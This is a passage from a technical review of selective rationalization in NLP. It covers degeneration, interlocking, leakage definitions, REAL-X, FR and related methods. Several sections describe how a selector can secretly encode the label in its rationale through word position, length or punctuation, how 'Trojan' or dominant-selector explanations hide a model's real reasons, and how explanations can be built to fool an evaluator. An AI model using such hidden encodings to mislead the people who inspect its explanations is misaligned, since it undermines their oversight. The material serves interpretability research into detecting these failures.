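where *L*ₚ is the predictor's loss, *L*꜀ is the complement predictor's loss and *h* is a margin that the researcher chooses. With *h* at 0.5 and *L*ₚ at 0.3, the penalty is 0.4 if *L*꜀ is 0.4, and it disappears once *L*꜀ reaches 0.8. The complement predictor trains to lower its loss while the selector trains to raise it, so the useful words should move into the rationale.

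They also propose a label-aware selector, which they call introspective. A separate classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector then chooses words using both the text and the predicted label. This should make the selection more accurate, but it also makes it easier for the selector to learn a code, such as picking a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The label-aware selector therefore needs the complement predictor.

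Their theorem states that a selection is a global minimum of the training loss if it meets three conditions: the rationale predicts the label as well as the full text does, the remaining words are less informative by at least the margin, and the rationale is short and has few pieces. The proof matches each condition to one term of the loss and assumes predictors of sufficient capacity. It does not show that gradient descent will find such a selection, or that one exists. For example, if a reviewer makes the same complaint in five sentences, any short rationale will leave some of them out, so the remaining words will still be informative.

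The table shows accuracy and precision on full beer reviews with 10% of the words selected, followed by two accuracies on the same reviews cut down to the parts about appearance.

| Model | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision | Appearance only: accuracy from rationale | Appearance only: accuracy from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
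| The same with complement predictor | 83.45 | 86.54 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same with complement predictor | 86.16 | 85.67 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

With the label-aware selector alone, accuracy nearly matches that of a network that reads the full reviews (87.59%). But precision drops, and the words left out predict the label almost as well as the rationale does, as one would expect if the selection were a code for the label. Adding the complement predictor largely corrects these problems. For the original model, its clearest benefit is in recall, which rises from 80.0% to 85.2% when 20% of the words are selected. Even in the best case, a predictor using only the leftover words is still right 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

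Two human evaluators also read appearance reviews with the rationale blanked out. When the original model had selected the rationale, they guessed the sentiment correctly for 63.5% of reviews and judged the remaining text insufficient for 43.5%. For the label-aware model with the complement predictor, the figures were 58.0% and 54.0%.

### When the predictor gets used to a poor selection

Interlocking can occur even when every candidate rationale is informative. In *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) imagine two-sentence texts in which the first sentence is more informative about the label. The selector starts by selecting the second sentence, and the predictor learns to classify from it. If the selector then switches to the first sentence, the predictor makes large errors because it has not been trained on such sentences.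 The loss rises, and training pushes the selector back to the second sentence.

They illustrate this with the following losses:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The best combination of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. But once training reaches the combination with a loss of 2, neither part can lower the loss alone. Changing only the selector raises it to 10, and changing only the predictor raises it to 20.

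Changing the selector gradually does not help either. Suppose it picks sentence 1 with probability *p*. The average loss is 20 − 19*p* with the first predictor and 2 + 8*p* with the second. Even if training always used the better of the two, the loss would rise from 2 at *p* = 0 to about 7.3 at *p* = 2/3 before falling to 1 at *p* = 1.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards, when the predictor is the best one for each selection policy. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in *p*, and taking the lowest line at each *p* gives a concave curve. The low points therefore lie at the ends, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can get stuck at a bad end.

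Soft attention avoids this because the predictor receives every sentence at some strength. Under certain assumptions, its loss curve is valley-shaped, but the lowest point usually mixes the two sentences and can give more weight to the less informative one. Sparsemax does not solve the problem because the predictor is not trained on sentences with zero weight.

The A2R method uses the selector's output both as attention weights and as selection probabilities. One predictor uses the weighted full text and a second uses only the selected words. Training reduces both predictors' losses and the gap between their predictions. Only the second predictor is used at test time, so unselected words still cannot affect its prediction.

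### Tying the predictor to the full text

Other remedies also use the full text to make the predictor less dependent on early selections. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) observed in *FR* that the predictor learns faster than the selector and can therefore fit poor rationales before the selector improves. In their runs, rationales were best when the predictor's learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was about a fifth of the selector's.

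Their method, folded rationalization (FR), avoids this tuning by giving both parts the same encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Each part adds only a small output layer. The model runs the encoder on the full text to select words, then on the selected words alone to make its prediction.

The FR paper includes a proof that, at the optimum, FR gives the same output for any two rationales made up only of uninformative tokens, so a dash could not signal a label. One step of the proof is weak because it infers that two selections are equal from the fact that their predictions are equal, although different selections can lead to the same prediction. The experiments therefore support the method better than the theorem does.

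Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, reason that a sentiment classifier should respond to "great movie" much as it does to "this is a great movie". They add two terms to the predictor's loss:

- The first compares the network's internal features for rationales and for full texts. It computes the mean of each feature over a batch, along with its spread and higher moments up to the fifth, and penalises the differences.
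- The second compares the prediction from each rationale with that of a teacher, a classifier that they train on full texts beforehand.

The first term compares averages over a batch, so it can be small even when individual rationales differ a lot from their texts. The method also builds on an earlier design whose selector receives the true label as input, so its rationales support an answer the model was given and did not have to find itself.

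Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, point out that an extra module can also adapt to bad selections if it is trained jointly with the rest of the model. They therefore train a predictor on full texts first and freeze it so that it cannot adapt. During the main training, they use it to align the rationale with the full text. Across five models trained on one hotel dataset, higher accuracy on the full text was associated with greater overlap between rationales and human markings, which supports checking against the full text. They report F1 scores up to 8.6% higher than those of earlier methods. However, the frozen predictor was trained only on complete texts, so a rationale of a few words is an out-of-distribution input for it.

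Liu, Wang and colleagues compared FR with the original design, distribution matching and A2R. The table gives overlap with human markings as an F1 score out of 100. All the methods select about as many words as the annotators did.

| Method | Beer: look | Beer: smell | Beer: palate | Hotel: location | Hotel: service | Hotel: cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
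| Distribution matching | 70.7 | 59.3 | 52.0 | 53.1 | 43.3 | 33.7 |
| A2R | 72.5 | 63.2 | 57.4 | 43.1 | 37.2 | 33.3 |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |

FR has the highest score in every column. A2R and distribution matching each beat the original design on only four of the six aspects, so their advantage is much less certain than their own papers suggest. The comparison comes from the FR paper, which adapted A2R to select single tokens.

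They also deliberately planted a code. Before joint training on palate, they trained the selector to pick the first token for one label and omit it for the other. They stopped when this choice matched the label at roughly the rate in the first column, then trained the selector jointly with a fresh predictor.

| Strength of the planted code | Original design: accuracy | Original design: overlap | FR: accuracy | FR: overlap |
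|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| About 66% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| About 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| About 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

The original design still predicts 87.6% of the labels correctly when its overlap score has fallen to 8.8, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would not notice a problem. The experiment also shows how the first two failures can combine, since interlocking can preserve a code that was present at the start. FR resists this better, but its overlap still falls from 67.0 without a planted code to 51.0 with the strongest one.

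### Words that predict without being the reason

Even if training finds the best possible solution, the rationale can be wrong because of what the objective rewards. The usual objective, as *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) sets it out, is to choose the rationale *Z* that has the greatest mutual information with the label *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*(*Y*) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone sees the text. *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the rationale. The selector cannot change *H*(*Y*), so maximising the mutual information means minimising *H*(*Y* | *Z*). Researchers approximate it with the predictor's cross-entropy loss, which is low when the predictor gives high probability to the correct label.

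The formula contains no term for why a word predicts the label. Suppose that half the beer reviews in a set are positive about look. Remarks about look predict the label correctly 80% of the time because some are vague, while remarks about taste predict it correctly 90% of the time because good-looking beers in this set usually taste good too. If the errors are equally common for both labels, the remarks about look carry 0.28 bits of information about the label and those about taste carry 0.53. The objective is therefore higher for a rationale about taste, even though the label is a rating of look.

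A complement predictor makes this worse because it pushes the selector to put every word that helps predict the label into the rationale, which would include the remarks about taste.

Invariant rationalization, which Chang, Zhang, Yu and Jaakkola proposed in 2020, changes the objective to favor rationales whose relation to the label stays the same across several environments, which are groups of texts collected under different conditions. If remarks about taste predict the label for look 90% of the time in one group and 60% in another, while remarks about look predict it 80% of the time in both, the remarks about look are the stable choice. The method needs groups in which the misleading correlation differs, because it cannot separate taste from look if the two are equally correlated in every group.

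Huang and colleagues reprint scores from the 2020 paper. When the models selected between 16% and 18% of the words, the original design had F1 scores of 12.3 for appearance, 34.3 for smell and 21.6 for palate. The complement predictor raised these scores by one or two points. Invariant rationalization reached 53.5, 42.6 and 48.0. Its advantage was largest for appearance, where the other two methods selected mostly the wrong passages.

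### Correlations that the selector creates

Lei and colleagues' filtered beer reviews should contain fewer misleading correlations, but in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that the selector can introduce new ones even into clean data. Suppose every review contains a full stop, so the presence of one doesn't help predict the label. If positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the selector picks a full stop in 80% of the positive ones and 20% of the negative ones, then 80% of the reviews with a selected full stop are positive. The predictor learns this pattern, and its feedback tends to make the selector strengthen it.

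On this account, the error comes from confusing two probabilities. Training estimates the probability of the label given the rationale and this particular selector, but researchers treat it as the probability given the rationale alone. The selector's choices can make two variables dependent even if they are independent in the data. This account also covers degeneration, so it mainly adds an explanation of how the code arises and a way to detect it.

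One of their experiments trained a selector only to choose 10% of the words, with no reward for correct labels. A predictor trained on these arbitrary selections reached about 95% accuracy, whereas a predictor trained on full texts got about 58% on the same selections. But the first predictor did poorly on validation reviews, so it may have memorised its training examples. Training also did not reward the selector for creating a code. The experiment therefore shows how easily a predictor fits meaningless input, but it isn't strong evidence that the selector caused the correlation.

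A more direct test uses an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has learned that a full stop means "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. The attacker has a harder time when the predictor relies on praise for the beer's appearance, because a negative review often contains no such praise. To correct the predictor, Liu, Niu and colleagues alternate between training the attacker and training the predictor to give every label equal probability when it receives the attacker's words.

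An obvious objection is that negative reviews can also contain real praise. The attacker would find it, and the correction would teach the predictor to ignore it. They calculate that the predictor's confidence in a positive phrase settles at

1 − *P*₂ / (2*P*₁ + 2*P*₂)

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain the phrase. If the phrase is equally common in both, the result is 0.75. If it occurs in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, it is 0.875. The correction therefore weakens real evidence without reversing it, as long as praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

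The attacks usually succeeded against the original design and about half the time after the correction. Some may have used real remarks about another aspect, so the high success rate does not prove that every attack used meaningless tokens.

The correction raised the original design's F1 score in all nine beer settings (three aspects at three rationale lengths). The gains ranged from 0.9 to 9.0 points, and the largest was for appearance with 10% of the words, where the score rose from 48.8 to 57.8. On hotel service, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1. FR also improved, but only by 0.2 to 2.9 points on the hotel reviews. All the text results come from a single random seed, and Guerreiro and Martins's results varied widely between seeds, so the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than the size of any one of them.

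Some recent work replaces the mutual-information objective altogether. *Breaking Free from MMI* proposes probing how the network uses its input. Liu, Niu and colleagues mention a replacement that uses the norm, or length, of the vector in the network's final layer instead of the cross-entropy loss.

### Pretrained transformers as selectors

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that existing training methods selected worse words with BERT than with recurrent networks, even though BERT, a transformer, has already learned from large amounts of text. On remarks about smell, the original design had an F1 score of 41.8 with a one-layer recurrent network, 44.9 with three layers and 32.0 with BERT. FR scored 50.2, 53.7 and 39.5. The reviews in this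 test were short, and the ratings for different aspects were still correlated, so these scores are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.

They also counted cases in which BERT predicted correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale. A rationale counted as nearly meaningless if it overlapped with the human one by at most 20% and a minimum share of it was punctuation or function words such as "the" and "with". With that minimum set at 30%, 47.7% of the test texts met these conditions, but at 50%, only 12.4% did. The 30% minimum is too low, because many ordinary English phrases consist of at least 30% function words.

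Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to the last layers of BERT, where the vectors for different tokens in a text become very similar. A selector that uses these vectors has trouble distinguishing an informative word from a comma. Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers to select words and the remaining five to predict. It discards some tokens at the sixth layer and more at the seventh. Another loss term compares the prediction from the rationale with the prediction from the full text.

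On the short reviews with BERT, PLMR scored 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for smell and 50.2 for palate, compared with 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 for the best earlier methods. PLMR also beat recurrent models on longer reviews. For example, it scored 81.9 against 72.8 for smell when each selected about 20% of the words. With five other pretrained transformers, PLMR scored between 87.5 and 89.3 for appearance, close to the 89.0 it scored with BERT, so the gain does not depend on BERT.

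The method may weaken the guarantee that unselected words cannot affect the prediction. Yuan and colleagues describe the predictor's input as the selected words alone, but the predictor consists of the transformer's later layers, which normally receive vectors from the earlier ones. Those vectors contain information from the surrounding text. If the predictor receives them, it can use information from words outside the rationale even though the mask has removed those words' positions.

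### Results beyond beer and hotel reviews

Tests by a second research group, Yuan and colleagues, support some of the gains. FR beat the original design with both sizes of recurrent network and with BERT. But these tests also used beer reviews, and the human-marked beer reviews are a poor test for codes that appear only in negative texts. Liu, Niu and colleagues list 923 positive and 13 negative reviews in the marked set for appearance, so a selector could choose sensible phrases in the positive reviews and a dash in the negative ones and still score almost as well. The marked hotel reviews are about evenly divided between positive and negative.

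The complement predictor has the broadest evidence on text, although that evidence comes from its inventors. Yu, Chang and colleagues tested it on classifying the relation between two marked words in a sentence, with 19 classes. Accuracy using only the rationale rose from 73.5% to 75.0%, and accuracy using only the remaining words fell from 36.8% to 30.9%.

Yu, Chang and colleagues also tested the complement predictor on matching question bodies from AskUbuntu. With the original design, the rationales gave a mean average precision of 43.6, lower than the 47.8 from the unselected words. Adding the complement predictor raised the score for the rationales to 48.6 and lowered the score for the unselected words to 46.1, while the complete bodies gave 51.6. The rationales became more useful than the unselected words, but only slightly. Yu, Chang and colleagues note that these questions contain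 many informative words, which are hard to fit into a short selection.

The attack-based correction has been tested on graphs, where the rationale is a set of nodes instead of words. With the correction, the original design's average F1 score over five seeds rose from 36.4 to 40.0 on one dataset and from 43.2 to 44.6 on another. The standard deviations were between 2.5 and 3.8 points, so the second gain could easily be due to chance.

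The papers that introduced FR, distribution matching, the frozen predictor and PLMR report real-world results only on beer and hotel reviews. The paper that introduced A2R also used two synthetic datasets, but A2R had mixed results in the later comparison on beer and hotel reviews.

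## How a selection can carry hidden information about the answer

DeYoung and colleagues call select-then-predict models faithful by construction. The argument has three steps:

1. The predictor receives only the words that the selector chose.
2. Words outside the rationale therefore cannot affect the prediction.
3. The words in the rationale therefore explain the prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) write in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that the literature accepts a rationale as faithful once step 1 provably holds. But step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, because the unselected words also influenced the selector's choice. Step 3 also assumes that the predictor uses the meaning of the selected words, not their position or number. Degeneration is a training failure that violates this assumption, but a selection can carry hidden information even when training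 works perfectly.

### A code that ignores the words

Yu, Chang and colleagues describe a code in which the selector signals the label by picking the first or last word, but neighbouring positions also work. Suppose a selector picks the first word of every positive film review and the second word of every negative one. The predictor receives the review with all the unselected words blanked out, so it can infer the label from the position of the remaining word.

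| Review | Selector's hidden decision | What the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb | Positive | "The" in position 1 | Positive |
| The plot was dreadful | Negative | "plot" in position 2 | Negative |
| Dreadful title, wonderful film | Positive | "Dreadful" in position 1 | Positive |
| A superb cast, completely wasted | Negative | "superb" in position 2 | Negative |

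In the last two rows, the selected word suggests the wrong label, yet the prediction is right. The predictor would give the same four answers even if those positions held random words.

Deleting the unselected words instead of blanking them out would hide the positions of the selected words from the predictor, but the selector could still encode the label in other ways. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that picks the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one, so the length of the rationale gives the label. A complement predictor, which penalises the selector for leaving informative words unselected, would not rule this out, because the selector could pass on all the relevant words along with the cue, and the predictor could use only the cue. The extra words would make the rationale look more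 reasonable and so help to hide the code.

Such codes can be the best possible solution to the training problem. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider a selector and a predictor trained jointly on any input made up of features, such as words or pixels. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with the number of selected features. They prove that the optimal selector then picks at most one feature per input. The proof assigns each class its own position, so in a review of 145 words, the position of a single selected word could signal any of 145 classes.

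If the input leaves the label uncertain, different masks can encode different probabilities. Selecting at most two of 145 words already allows 10,586 masks, enough to encode a probability quite precisely. However, the lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an existing joint method that uses a Gumbel-softmax relaxation, on images of handwritten digits. With one selected pixel out of 784, the predictor classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw every pixel. No single pixel's value can distinguish ten digits that well, so the position of the selected pixel must have carried the answer.

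### Training the predictor on random masks

The code works because the predictor trains on the selector's masks and can learn what they signal. REAL-X, the alternative that Jethani and colleagues propose, trains the predictor on random masks instead. Each feature stays in with probability 0.5, regardless of the input. The two parts have separate objectives:

- The predictor maximises the average of log *q*(*y* | input under a random mask).
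- The selector maximises the average of log *q*(*y* | input under its own mask) − λ · (number of selected features).

Here *q* is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label *y*, and λ sets the penalty for each selected feature. The selector's choices never influence how the predictor learns. In the film example, a predictor trained this way would have been given "The" in position 1 in both positive and negative reviews, so it would give both labels about equal probability. The selector would gain nothing from the code and would have to find words that are informative in themselves.

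EVAL-X uses the same idea for evaluation. It trains a separate model on random masks, then uses that model to predict labels from another method's explanations. Jethani and colleagues prefer this to retraining a model on the explanations, because a retrained model could also learn the code. The table shows their results on the digits. BASE-X is a control that optimises its selector as REAL-X does but trains it jointly with the predictor.

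| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE (another joint method) | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls to about the level of guessing. The most informative comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, which shows that joint training, not the optimiser, causes most of the drop. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the next best method's was 2.29. These rankings are evidence of plausibility, but they do not test what the predictor used.

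On long texts, random masks rarely keep as few words as a typical rationale does. In a 145-word review, they keep about 72 words on average and practically never as few as 20, so a typical rationale is an out-of-distribution input for the predictor and for EVAL-X. Jethani and colleagues show that an ideally trained evaluator would give the right probabilities for every subset of features, but they concede that training may fall short of this. They don't test REAL-X on text.

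### Formal definitions of a leak

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, define two kinds of leak. Write *x*ᵢₙ for the values of the selected features, *x*ₑₓ for the values of the unselected ones, and *h* for the mask. A selector has no label leakage if, for every selection it can make,

*p*(*y* | *x*ᵢₙ) = *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢₙ, the selector chose *h*)

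It has no feature leakage if

*p*(*x*ₑₓ | *x*ᵢₙ) = *p*(*x*ₑₓ | *x*ᵢₙ, the selector chose *h*)

Someone who knows the selected values should learn nothing more about the label or the hidden values from the selector's choice of features.

Their example has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
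| 1 | 1 | Feature 1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Feature 2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Feature 2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

If we know only that feature 1 is 1, the label is equally likely to be 1 or 2. But this selector shows feature 1 only when both features are 1, so anyone who knows this rule can infer that feature 2 is also 1 and the label is 2. The model predicts every label correctly while hiding 62.5% of the feature values.

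Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector has no leakage of either kind if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it selects. REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, but its selector reads the entire input, so its selections can still depend on values it leaves out.

Their own method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), does guarantee it. SUWR starts with everything hidden and reveals features in steps. Each decision to reveal another feature or to stop depends only on the values already revealed, and no step can hide a feature again. SUWR must therefore choose the first feature without seeing any of the input. It could not, for example, scan a beer review and go straight to the phrase about colour.

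These definitions of leakage are strict. Suppose a selector always picks the strongest word of praise or blame. If it picks "decent", a reader who knows the rule can infer that the hidden words do not include "superb". That counts as leakage, although few readers would object to the rationale. Almost any selector that chooses words by comparing them with others will leak in this sense. The definitions are therefore more useful for measuring leakage than for rejecting every selector that leaks.

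Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a narrower definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation is encoding if, with positive probability, it shows feature values for which the label still depends on the fact that the selector chose those features, even when those values are known. Apart from technicalities, this is the same as label leakage. Under this definition, a selector may reveal information about hidden features if that information has no bearing on the label.

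Encoding does not require an odd code like the one in the film example. Puli and colleagues construct a case with three features *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9. If *c* is 0, it equals *b* with probability 0.9. The selector shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0. It always shows the relevant feature, but it never shows *c*, which made that feature relevant. When a reader sees *a* = 1, the value alone supports a label of 1 with probability

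0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

because *a* is irrelevant half the time. The choice of *a* reveals that *c* is 1 and raises the probability to 0.9.

They use this case to show a limit of EVAL-X, which in this version scores an explanation by the average log-probability that the shown values alone give to the label:

| What the selector shows | Encoding? | EVAL-X score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
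| *a* or *b*, depending on *c* | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always *a* | No | −0.61 |
| Always *c* | No | −0.69 |
| *c* and the relevant one of *a* and *b* | No | −0.33 |

The last row has the highest possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that no encoding explanation can reach this maximum, and they call EVAL-X a weak detector for this reason. But if an explanation may contain only one feature, the encoding selector scores highest. Rationales are short on purpose, so in practice they usually can't reach the maximum. The score also becomes less reliable when explanations are designed to do well on it, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) includes encoded explanations constructed to do well on EVAL-X.

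Puli and colleagues therefore measure encoding as the average mutual information between the label and whether the shown features were selected, given their values. This quantity is zero exactly when an explanation is not encoding, and it is about 0.15 bits in the three-feature case. Their score, STRIPE-X, ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They report using it to find encoding in explanations that large language models gave for the sentiment of film reviews.

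*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) uses "label leakage" for a different problem, which comes from giving the true label to a post-hoc method that explains one chosen class, rather than from a code that a selector and a predictor share. Such a method can give low scores to words that count against the label. In the paper's example, a discharge summary says that a patient "denies chest pain", and omitting "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%.

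### Features that act as switches

The hidden feature *c* in the three-feature case decides which other feature matters. Jethani and colleagues call this a control-flow feature and prove that joint training tends to omit it when the branches depend on distinct sets of features. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) extend the result to what they call switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. For example, a café's profit might depend on hot chocolate sales below 20°C and on iced drink sales above it. The temperature matters every day, but only in whether it is above or below 20°C.

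Their proof starts from an honest selector that always includes the temperature, then changes it to leave the temperature out on warm days. The predictor learns to treat a missing temperature as "20°C or more". Every prediction stays the same, but the rationale has one feature fewer on warm days, so the usual loss is lower, by the penalty for that feature, for the dishonest pair. The same change works for whichever range is most common, so a jointly trained model can omit the switch at least as often as that range occurs without losing accuracy. Unlike the earlier results, this one covers numerical outcomes, any number of classes, and branches that use the same features.

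Ellinson and colleagues tested the prediction on three synthetic datasets, with 20 runs on each. The switch was a feature that is negative half the time, so joint training could leave it out of the selection in 50% of cases. INVASE identified it as important in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, while REAL-X did so every time. When they corrected INVASE's errors on the switch by hand, the share of important features it found rose from 83–90% to over 99%, so the leak accounted for nearly all of its omissions.

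Hide&Seek, their method, keeps joint training but replaces unselected features with random values from the data instead of blanks, so a missing temperature looks like an ordinary one. It also identified the switch in a median of 100% of cases and trained in five seconds, compared with 76 for REAL-X.

Two limits matter for text. First, a predictor can in principle detect random replacements because they don't fit the values around them. This did not happen in the tests, even with strongly correlated features, but those tests used tables of numbers, and a random word in a sentence is much easier to detect. Second, each feature's mask value is a fraction between 0 and 1, but only features above 0.5 count as important. A feature at 0.4 would count as unimportant although the predictor receives 40% of its value.

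### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a Trojan explanation if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. Besides codes in the mask, they describe arbitrary mappings, such as selecting commas for one class and full stops for another, and default classes, where the predictor infers a class from the absence of evidence for any other.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from its mask alone, without any words. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier matched the decisions of Lei and colleagues' model 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On news topics it reached 41.4%, compared with 25%. The figures were lower for FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, at 54.2% and 35.4%. On a set of medical texts, the classifier did barely better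 than guessing with the masks from Lei and colleagues' model (33.5% against 33.3%).

Another classifier used only the length of the rationale and its counts of punctuation marks and capital letters. On the film reviews, it agreed with Lei and colleagues' model 57.8% of the time. The same features taken from the full texts gave 51.2% agreement, so selection had made these superficial features more informative.

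These results show that the masks contain information about the answer, but not that the predictor uses it. A selector that only picked out relevant evidence would also produce masks that reveal the answer if, for example, disappointed reviewers tended to put their verdict in the last sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that nothing guarantees the predictor ignores this information.

Their other objection, the dominant selector, does not depend on a code. They imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. Suppose a model classifies the review as negative because the word "Iran" was correlated with negative reviews in the training data, and changing it to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The selector, trained to imitate human rationales, passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which reads it in its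 ordinary sense and gives the expected answer. A person reading this explanation would see an innocent mistake about one word and would not suspect a prejudice against a country.

Training on random masks, as in REAL-X, does not prevent this. The predictor would still treat "disappointed" as negative, and the selector could still choose that word because of "Iran". The selector can therefore determine the outcome through its choice of words, even if the predictor interprets each word it receives correctly.

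### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg trace both problems to uncertainty about what a rationale is meant to be. A reader may take it as a summary made before any decision, or as evidence for a decision already made. A jointly trained selector guarantees neither. Its selection could be a genuine summary only if the selector had no access to the task, and they know of no model built that way.

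They propose to make the rationale evidence, in a procedure called predict-select-verify:

1. The predictor classifies the full text.
2. The selector looks for a subset of words that supports the decision.
3. The program runs the predictor on this subset and accepts it only if the decision is the same.

The selector can no longer affect the decision, so encoding the answer in the selection would serve no purpose. The decision is also as accurate as the full-text model's, whereas select-then-predict models often lose accuracy. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg compiled from earlier papers and their own runs, Lei and colleagues' design made 160% more errors on the Movie Reviews dataset than a comparable full-text model, and FRESH made 20% more. The architectures in the compilation vary, however.

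The drawback is that the rationale might not contain the words that caused the decision. In the film example, the full-text classifier could predict "negative" because of "Iran", the selector could select "disappointed", and the check would succeed because that word alone also leads to "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the rationale does not include all the evidence the predictor used. Their procedure therefore guarantees a kind of sufficiency, but it no longer guarantees that the predictor receives only the selected words.

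Zheng and colleagues also object that the check runs the predictor on text with missing words, where its output may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this problem by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

### A selector that people cannot predict

Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep selection before prediction, but they argue that a rationale explains a decision only if people understand how the selector chose it. Otherwise the hard part of the decision has only moved from one neural network to another.

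Zheng and colleagues tested this on film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, using Lei and colleagues' model and the HardKuma model from Bastings and colleagues. Each model selected about a quarter of the words. They replaced one word in a sentence with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept the cases where the prediction did not change. People checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 preserved the sentiment, and that the same rationale was still adequate in all 91.

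| | Lei and colleagues' model | HardKuma |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 22.6% | 33.5% |
| Changes that occurred at the replaced word | 78.3% | 29.6% |

With HardKuma, about 70% of the changes affected some other word, often five or more words away. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences in ten real examples. They got 45 of 80 pairs right, which is not statistically distinguishable from guessing.

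The experiment supports the claim that these selectors are hard to predict, but it is not evidence of a code. Most changes involved a single word, and a word near the selector's threshold can drop out for trivial reasons. Ten examples are also very few for learning how a neural network behaves.

### Information inside a token's vector

In all the leaks so far, the choice of words carries the hidden information. With transformers, the vectors that represent the words can carry it too. Each layer of a transformer like BERT replaces a token's vector with one that mixes in information from the other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "the" also contains information about the sentence around it.

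In a made-up example, each token has a vector of two numbers. "The" is (1, 0), "dreadful" is (0, −1) and "wonderful" is (0, 1). A layer gives "the" a new vector made of 80% of its own and 20% of the other word's:

- next to "dreadful": 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, −1) = (0.8, −0.2)
- next to "wonderful": 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.2)

If the selector picks only "the" and the predictor receives this new vector, the sign of the second number gives the sentiment. The rationale is the same uninformative word in the same position in both cases, so inspecting the masks would not reveal the leak.

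Random masks don't help here either, because a predictor trained on such vectors can learn to read the sentiment from whichever tokens the mask keeps. An EVAL-X evaluator that used the same vectors would have the same problem.

The remedy is to discard the selected tokens' vectors and run the predictor on those tokens alone. FR does this, while PLMR may still let information from unselected words through. A simple test is to fix the mask by hand, change an unselected word and run the model again. If the prediction changes by more than rounding error, information is getting past the mask.

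### What "faithful by construction" still guarantees

If the predictor receives only the selected words themselves, changing the other words still cannot change the prediction unless it changes the selection. Anyone can also rerun the predictor on the rationale and get the same decision. An ordinary classifier with a separate highlighter guarantees neither property.

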